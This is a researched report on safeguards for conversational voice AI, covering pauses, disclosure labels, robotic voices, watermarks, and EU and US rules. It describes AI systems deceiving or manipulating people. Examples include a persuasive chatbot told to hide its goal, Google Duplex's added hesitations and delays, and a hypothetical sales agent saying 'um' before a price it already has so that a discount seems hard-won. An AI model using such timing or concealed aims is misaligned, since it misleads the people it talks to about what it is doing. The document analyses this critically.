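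A safeguard that pauses only when the system detects distress would miss many of the people who need it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), three of four live voice systems approved a wire transfer for a frightened-sounding caller in all five runs, and the fourth, OpenAI's, did so in four of five. Human listeners easily heard the intended emotion in the recordings. A rule based on the action, such as pausing before any first payment to a new account, doesn't depend on the system's ability to detect emotion.

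None of these experiments tested an enforced pause in a spoken conversation. A fraudster on another phone could keep talking to the user during the pause. Users might also think the bank is using the pause to check the account, and feel safer about a payment that nobody has checked.

### Spoken reminders and labels

A periodic reminder that the voice is an AI is the most explicit cue, and some AI disclosure rules already include one. Listeners who misread it are most likely to take it for a formality, like the notice that a call may be recorded. The best evidence on its effects comes from experiments with written labels.

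In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat by text with a persuasive bot about one of 60 policies. The bot behaved identically for everyone. One group saw no label, and a second saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both marking the content as AI-generated. A third group also read the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

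| Disclosure | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. In the labelled group, 97.8% of people remembered the label, so few had overlooked it. Disclosing the purpose halved the effect. People who knew the purpose argued back more and found the bot colder and more manipulative.

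One explanation is that the label told people nothing new, since 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. This can't be the full explanation, because a label that did tell people something new made little difference in another study. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a written message about a policy. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written it and 39% thought a person had. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet persuasion differed by 0.11 points between the labelled and unlabelled groups (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), while the messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average. Older readers were partly an exception, as messages labelled as AI-written persuaded them about 3 points less than messages attributed to a human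 expert.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes, however, that people are often more sceptical of content labelled as coming from AI. In one study it describes, people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. Labels may therefore affect reliance on advice more than opinions about policy.

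These results weaken the case for using delays or tones to protect people from persuasion. At best, such cues reveal that the speaker is a machine, as the ineffective labels did, but not what the machine is trying to do. A voice agent could disclose its purpose in one sentence at the start of a call: "I'm an AI working for an insurance company, and I'm calling to sell you a policy." That takes about five seconds, roughly a quarter of the time the 1.2-second delays would add to a ten-minute call. But the disclosure has to be true, and operators have a reason to avoid it, because participants who read the bot's purpose also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

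Repeated reminders could also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They point out that people attached to companion chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human, and may confide in it for that reason, because it won't judge them. Reminding someone who feels isolated that their only support is a machine could deepen the isolation and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. If they are right, reminders may be better placed at the start of a call or before a purchase than in the middle of a conversation about loneliness.

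### A pace the user can set

GPT-Live slows down if the user asks, and OpenAI says it will also stay quiet and listen on request. Users are unlikely to mistake a delay they chose for deep thought or a fault, and they can turn it off when they are in a hurry. But "slow down" could mean slower speech or longer gaps, and only longer gaps give users silence in which to think.

Letting users set the pace of a conversation is a limited safeguard, because people who are being persuaded, or frightened into a payment, are the least likely to ask for more time. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who can set the pace make better decisions. A user-set pace makes most sense for everyday conversation, alongside a pre-payment pause that users can't switch off during the call.

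### Robotic voices and watermarks

A machine's voice can be made recognizable as artificial without changing its timing. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan propose that every talking AI pass its voice through a ring modulator, a device that multiplies sound by a steady tone. This splits each frequency in the voice into two. A 30 Hz tone, for example, turns a 200 Hz component into components at 170 and 230 Hz. The BBC used the effect for the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%.

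The proposal to distort the AI's voice avoids most of the problems with delays. The distortion affects every syllable, so it works on a one-second clip and in any language. It adds no delay, so the conversation keeps its rhythm, and listeners can't mistake it for a sign that the AI is thinking.

The audio effect Schneier and Raghavan describe could be mistaken for a bad line. Several readers who heard the samples on Schneier's blog said they sounded over-compressed or like a failing video call. One with slightly impaired hearing found the stronger sample almost too garbled to follow, and another felt discomfort through headphones. Schneier and Raghavan say the effect does not reduce intelligibility, but they report no listening test. A few comments can't replace a test, but they show that one should include people with hearing loss. The complaints concerned strengths of 25% and 40%, and a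 weaker effect might be clearer but less noticeable.

Watermarks, by contrast, are inaudible to the listener. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides a signal in the audio that software can detect. OpenAI added it to supported GPT-Live audio on 31 July 2026, and Wu and Ding (2026) say in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that all audio from that Google model carries it.

Such a watermark doesn't help someone during a call. They would have to suspect the voice, record it and upload the file to OpenAI's checking page, all while the caller was asking for an answer. The result might still be inconclusive. OpenAI warns that compression or noise can damage the watermark and that a clip may be too short, and a phone call can involve all three problems. The tool also looks only for signals from OpenAI's own products, so a voice without one could still come from another company's AI. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance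 for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the tool draws no firm conclusion when it detects nothing in an image, and the same caution applies to speech.

To protect people during a call, the phone would have to check for watermarks from every major developer and warn its owner immediately. Parts of such a system exist. Google's Scam Detection analyses calls on the device and interrupts with a sound and vibration when it detects signs of fraud. Another Google feature uses a silent signal between two phones to check whether a call really comes from a contact. Neither is a general detector of AI voices. For now, an audio watermark is mainly useful after a call, for example to a bank or journalist examining a recording.

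### When a delay passes for thought

The main objection to delays as a safeguard is that they could raise trust instead of lowering it. If a regulator required a delay to make machines seem less human, users might interpret the delay as thinking, as some of Tan and colleagues' participants did, and trust the answer more even though the system prepared it just as quickly as before. The problem would be worst for difficult advice, where a pause seems most like care and a wrong answer can do the most damage.

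Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that a company could add a "thinking" delay to make a poor model seem smarter. A legally required minimum delay would give that company an excuse to do so.

Even waits of 9 or 20 seconds didn't reliably make Tan and colleagues' participants trust the information more, and participants in Efendić and colleagues' studies judged slow algorithms slightly less favorably. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who used the three forcing designs, taken together, reported no more trust in the AI than those who saw its advice at once (3.72 compared with 3.91 out of 5, not a significant difference), although the screen during the 30-second wait said the AI was "processing the image". Together, these findings make a large rise in trust unlikely, but they are a poor basis for a rule because they don't let anyone predict whether a short,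 fixed delay will raise or lower trust.

A pause before a consequential step is easier to defend because the system can explain it: "I've finished. I'm waiting so that you can check the details." The explanation may work only in part, since people who were told to ignore a suspect's delay still held some of it against him. Giving the advice immediately and then pausing before accepting the user's decision should help more, because users can't mistake that silence for work on the advice.

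However, if the pause comes after the advice, people lose the chance to form their own view before they hear the machine's. That matters little for a payment the user has already requested. For a medical choice, it might be better to ask for the user's own view, then give the advice, then wait.

### Habituation and evasion

People may stop noticing a cue they hear constantly. Someone who has ten calls a week with 16 replies each would hear 160 tones a week. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr give the same warning about their disclosure of purpose, which people saw only once. Delays have a further problem. Friction works by interrupting a routine, but a wait before every reply soon becomes part of the routine.

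The natural remedy is to use the cue less often. A pause that occurs only before a large payment should stay noticeable for longer, especially if the question changes with the details of the payment. A person who rarely receives AI calls won't have grown used to the tone either. But no long-term experiments have tested any of these cues in speech, so we can only guess how quickly people stop noticing them.

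Fraudsters will leave the cue out. Schneier and Raghavan accept this, but reply that most AI speech will come from large companies' popular services, which can build the effect in. That would cover most AI voices but not those used by fraudsters, which are the most dangerous.

A widely used cue could make machine voices that lack it more convincing. Suppose that, of 100 calls from strangers, 50 come from people and 50 from machines, and that a listener can't tell the voices apart. Without any cue, the listener should think there is a 50% chance that a caller is a machine. If 40 of the machines carry the cue, only 10 of the 60 unmarked callers are machines, or 17%. The listener then has good reason to be less suspicious of an unmarked voice, which helps the 10 machines that omit the cue. Robotic voices and spoken disclosures have the same problem. Developers and phone companies can reduce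 it by teaching people that an unmarked caller may still be a machine, and by protecting payments no matter who is calling.

### Users who depend on fluent speech

The delay from these cues takes up 3% of a call on average, but it would burden some people much more. A sighted user can check a screen to see whether a request has gone through, but a blind user may have only the silence to judge by. Someone who uses voice for most tasks and hears 300 replies a day, each delayed by 1.2 seconds, would wait an extra six minutes a day. Exempting routine tasks such as reading messages aloud would remove most of that wait, and short progress phrases would make the remaining delays easier to interpret.

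People who stutter already have trouble with the timing of voice assistants. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), 36 of 59 people who stutter (61%) said assistants cut them off before they had finished. One said this made them feel they had to rush, "which makes my speech worse".

For them, the effect of a delay depends on what the system does during it. If it keeps listening, they have extra time to finish and may well prefer the delay. If it has already treated the turn as finished, it cuts them off and then makes them wait. Spoken confirmations can also cause trouble. Another participant reported blocking on words that begin with vowels, so a payment that requires the words "I agree" could be hard to complete. Confirming with a button would give the same protection. Some phones already let users hold down a button while they speak, so the assistant doesn't have to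 estimate when they have finished.

A mandatory robotic voice or tone would also affect people who can't speak and use a synthetic voice instead. Listeners would take them for machines, and some would hang up. A rule could exempt speech whose words come from a person, but the listener can't verify that during a call, and a fraudster could claim the exemption too.

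## What disclosure and manipulation rules say about timing

A company can disclose that a voice is artificial and still give it human-like timing. Google did both in 2018, and the laws passed since then deal mostly with disclosure.

### Google Duplex

Google Duplex phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings for Google Assistant users. Google played recordings of its calls at a developer conference in May 2018, and the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive them (Fortune, 2018).

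Timing was a large part of Duplex's design. According to *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), people expect an instant reply to a simple phrase such as "hello?". In extreme cases, Duplex answered in under 100 ms by skipping its main model and using faster, rougher methods, usually with a more hesitant reply. Google sometimes added a delay after a very complex sentence to make the conversation feel more natural. Duplex said "hmm" and "uh" where the software joined very different pieces of recorded speech and during artificial waits, to signal that it was still processing.

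Within days, Google promised to build in disclosure. When it began testing with real businesses, calls opened with "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client," according to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, but Google kept the hesitations. Scott Huffman, a Google vice president, said that a plainly digital voice had led to hang-ups and unfinished bookings. The Daily Herald reported that Google gave the same reason specifically for the "ums". Neither report includes figures, and a plainly digital voice differs from Duplex's in many ways besides hesitation, so this is weak evidence that "um" itself kept people on the line.

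### Europe's duty to tell people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide conversational AI to design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, such as audio watermarks, to their systems' output, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that it did not postpone the duty to tell people. Both duties now apply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

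The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the best indication of how regulators will read the law. Under them, a voice system should state at the start that it is AI. A tone can support that statement but can't replace it, so a beep before each reply would not be enough. Duplex's 2018 greeting might not comply either, because the Commission considers generic references to an "assistant" too ambiguous.

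One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, including those about insurance, money or health, those with AI companions, and those with children or elderly people. A system must also identify itself when someone asks or seems confused about what it is.

An AI agent acting for someone else must also say whom it represents. This tells people more than a label saying only that it is an AI, but less than the full disclosure of purpose that made a persuasive bot less effective.

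Article 50 lets a provider leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are talking to a machine. The factors the Commission lists include speech patterns and a human-sounding voice, so the exception will be harder to use for a system that answers in a quarter of a second and says "mhmm". Once the notice is given, Article 50 doesn't limit the system's timing.

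The guidelines also exempt systems that researchers build and use only for research, and give the example of an experiment on whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human. Researchers could therefore run the missing tests of sub-second timing without first telling participants which voice is artificial, provided they meet the usual ethical standards.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the same law bans some uses of AI outright. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, its prohibitions have been in place since 2 February 2025. The European Union amended the article in 2026 to add bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, but it left the ban on manipulation unchanged. That ban has four conditions, all of which must be met:

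1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

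The European Commission comes closest to addressing timing in its separate guidelines on Article 5. Their examples of subliminal techniques include "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters users' sense of time and makes them impatient or dependent. The guidelines don't mention gaps in speech. Unlike an image flashed too briefly to see, a gap is perceptible, but Bögels and colleagues' experiment suggests that listeners may not notice its influence. A lawyer could plausibly argue that timing meets the second condition.

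The ban can also cover techniques that a system learned without anyone intending it to. This matters for full-duplex models, which learn when to speak from examples. A developer could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody programmed a persuasive rhythm, although the Commission exempts incidental effects if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The third and fourth conditions are much harder to meet. No published experiment seems to have isolated any effect of timing on persuasion, let alone one strong enough to produce a harmful decision. The Commission also wants the ban interpreted narrowly and excludes lawful persuasion from it. Its most relevant example is a companion app that imitates human speech patterns, behaviour and emotions, makes users emotionally dependent and potentially contributes to suicidal behaviour. Timing could be one feature of such an app, but the case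 against the app would rest on the dependence and the harm.

Unlike Article 50, the ban can still apply after a system has identified itself. The Commission notes that deceptive techniques may distort decisions even when users are given a notice, and that people may be unable to resist an influence they know about. The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

EU consumer law has a lower threshold than Article 5. A regulator doesn't have to show significant harm, only that an unfair practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision to buy. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts that decision. For ordinary selling, consumer law is probably the better basis for a case about timing.

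### American rules

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity so as to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, so it may not cover telephone calls.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also repeat the notice and suggest a break at least every three hours. The law defines companion chatbots partly by their "anthropomorphic features", which could include backchannels, but it does not restrict those features. It excludes bots used only for customer service, as well as smart speakers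 that don't sustain a relationship with the user.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start and every three hours for users of any age. Most spoken conversations are much shorter than that, so few users will hear a second notice. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 were broader, covering services that simulate human personality and communication style for emotional interaction. They proposed notices, including a reminder to pause after two hours, and monitoring for dependence, but no limit on how quickly a machine could reply.

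The main US rule for phone calls is the FCC's February 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use these voices therefore generally need prior consent, which must be in writing for marketing calls, and they must identify the responsible business at the start of the call. The ruling depends on how the caller produces the voice, so these requirements apply no matter how human the timing sounds.

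The ruling doesn't require callers to say that the voice is AI, although the FCC proposed such a requirement later in 2024. A court could also decide that some AI voices fall outside the Act, because the US Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of it.

### One sales call under each rule

Suppose an AI agent phones someone who has agreed in writing to receive such calls. It begins, "I'm an AI, and I'm calling for your insurance company about a new policy." It answers every question in 250 ms, says "mhmm" while the customer talks, and says "um, let me see" before giving a price it already has.

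| Rule | Effect of the opening sentence | Limit on timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50 | Meets the basic duty, though insurance may call for reminders | None |
| EU Article 5 | Helps, but is not a complete defence | Only if the timing distorts decisions and significant harm is likely |
| EU consumer law | Does not excuse other misleading practices | Possible, if the hesitation misleads buyers |
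| California bot law | Removes liability, if the law covers the call at all | None |
| California companion law | Probably irrelevant to a sales agent | None |
| FCC ruling | Identifies the business, but consent is still necessary | None |

The call is probably lawful under all six, because most of these rules aim only to ensure that the customer knows the voice is a machine's. Timing can still affect a customer who knows this. They may feel listened to after an "mhmm" or think that a pause shows care. Repeating the notice every few minutes might not change those reactions.

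A regulator could also limit the cue itself, for example by forbidding sales agents to simulate hesitation when an answer is ready. Such a limit would be harder to enforce than a disclosure rule. Anyone can check a disclosure by listening to the first sentence of a recording, but an "um" sounds the same whether or not the system is still searching for an answer. An inspector would need the system's logs, which might show that the price was ready 900 ms before the agent began to hesitate.

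### What developers' policies cover

Developers' own policies could cover such behaviour without a new law. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It also rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses, and says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while helping them find other sources.

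In the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to mislead users by default, whether through false statements or by withholding information. In October 2025 it added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. For voice, the 2025 text called for concise, conversational responses and graceful handling of interruptions, but it treated these as matters of style. To prevent impersonation, OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to a set of approved voices and used software to detect when the model's output departed from them.

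Neither the constitution nor those versions of the Model Spec set limits on response latency, backchannels or simulated hesitation. Their general honesty rules could cover a misleading "um", but only if the model produces it. In a chain of three models, the language model may write a plain sentence, the synthesiser may add a breath, and an engineer may have chosen how long the system waits before speaking. A policy on the language model's conduct would not cover the breath or the wait. The same policy applies more naturally to a full-duplex model, which produces the "mhmm" itself.

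### Whether simulated hesitation deceives a user who knows

Deceiving people means leading them to believe something false. Defenders of simulated hesitation can argue that a user who knows the speaker is a machine forms no false belief. The "um" is then a convention, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. It also holds the machine's turn and signals that an answer is coming. If Google was right about the hang-ups, some people would rather talk to a machine that hesitates than to one that sounds mechanical.

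Critics can reply that a customer may know the agent is a machine and still think it is unsure, searching for something or reluctant to answer. The disclosure at the start does not correct these impressions. ITPro's *A look at Duplex, Google's creepy AI chatbot* describes a stricter position, that a robot should always sound like a robot so that nobody misunderstands.

The hang-ups on Google's calls suggest that human-sounding speech changed what people did, which counts against calling it a harmless convention. But they don't show that it deceived anyone, since hold music also keeps people on the line without deceiving them. Human-sounding speech is deceptive if it gives people a false idea of what the system is doing.

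By that standard, Duplex's hesitations were mixed. When it used rougher methods to answer in under 100 ms, a hesitant reply matched its real uncertainty, as it might for a person who had only half understood. An "uh" that covered a join between two recordings had nothing to do with uncertainty. The delay Google added after complex sentences could suggest effort the system wasn't making.

The insurance agent's "mhmm" is defensible if the system is processing what the customer says, but its "um" before a price it already has is not. The deception is more serious when it affects the bargain. If the agent says, "Um, let me see what I can do," and then offers a discount the company set before the call, the customer may believe the discount was hard to get and stop negotiating. Knowing that the agent is a machine doesn't prevent this mistake, because a machine could really have been searching for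 a better price.
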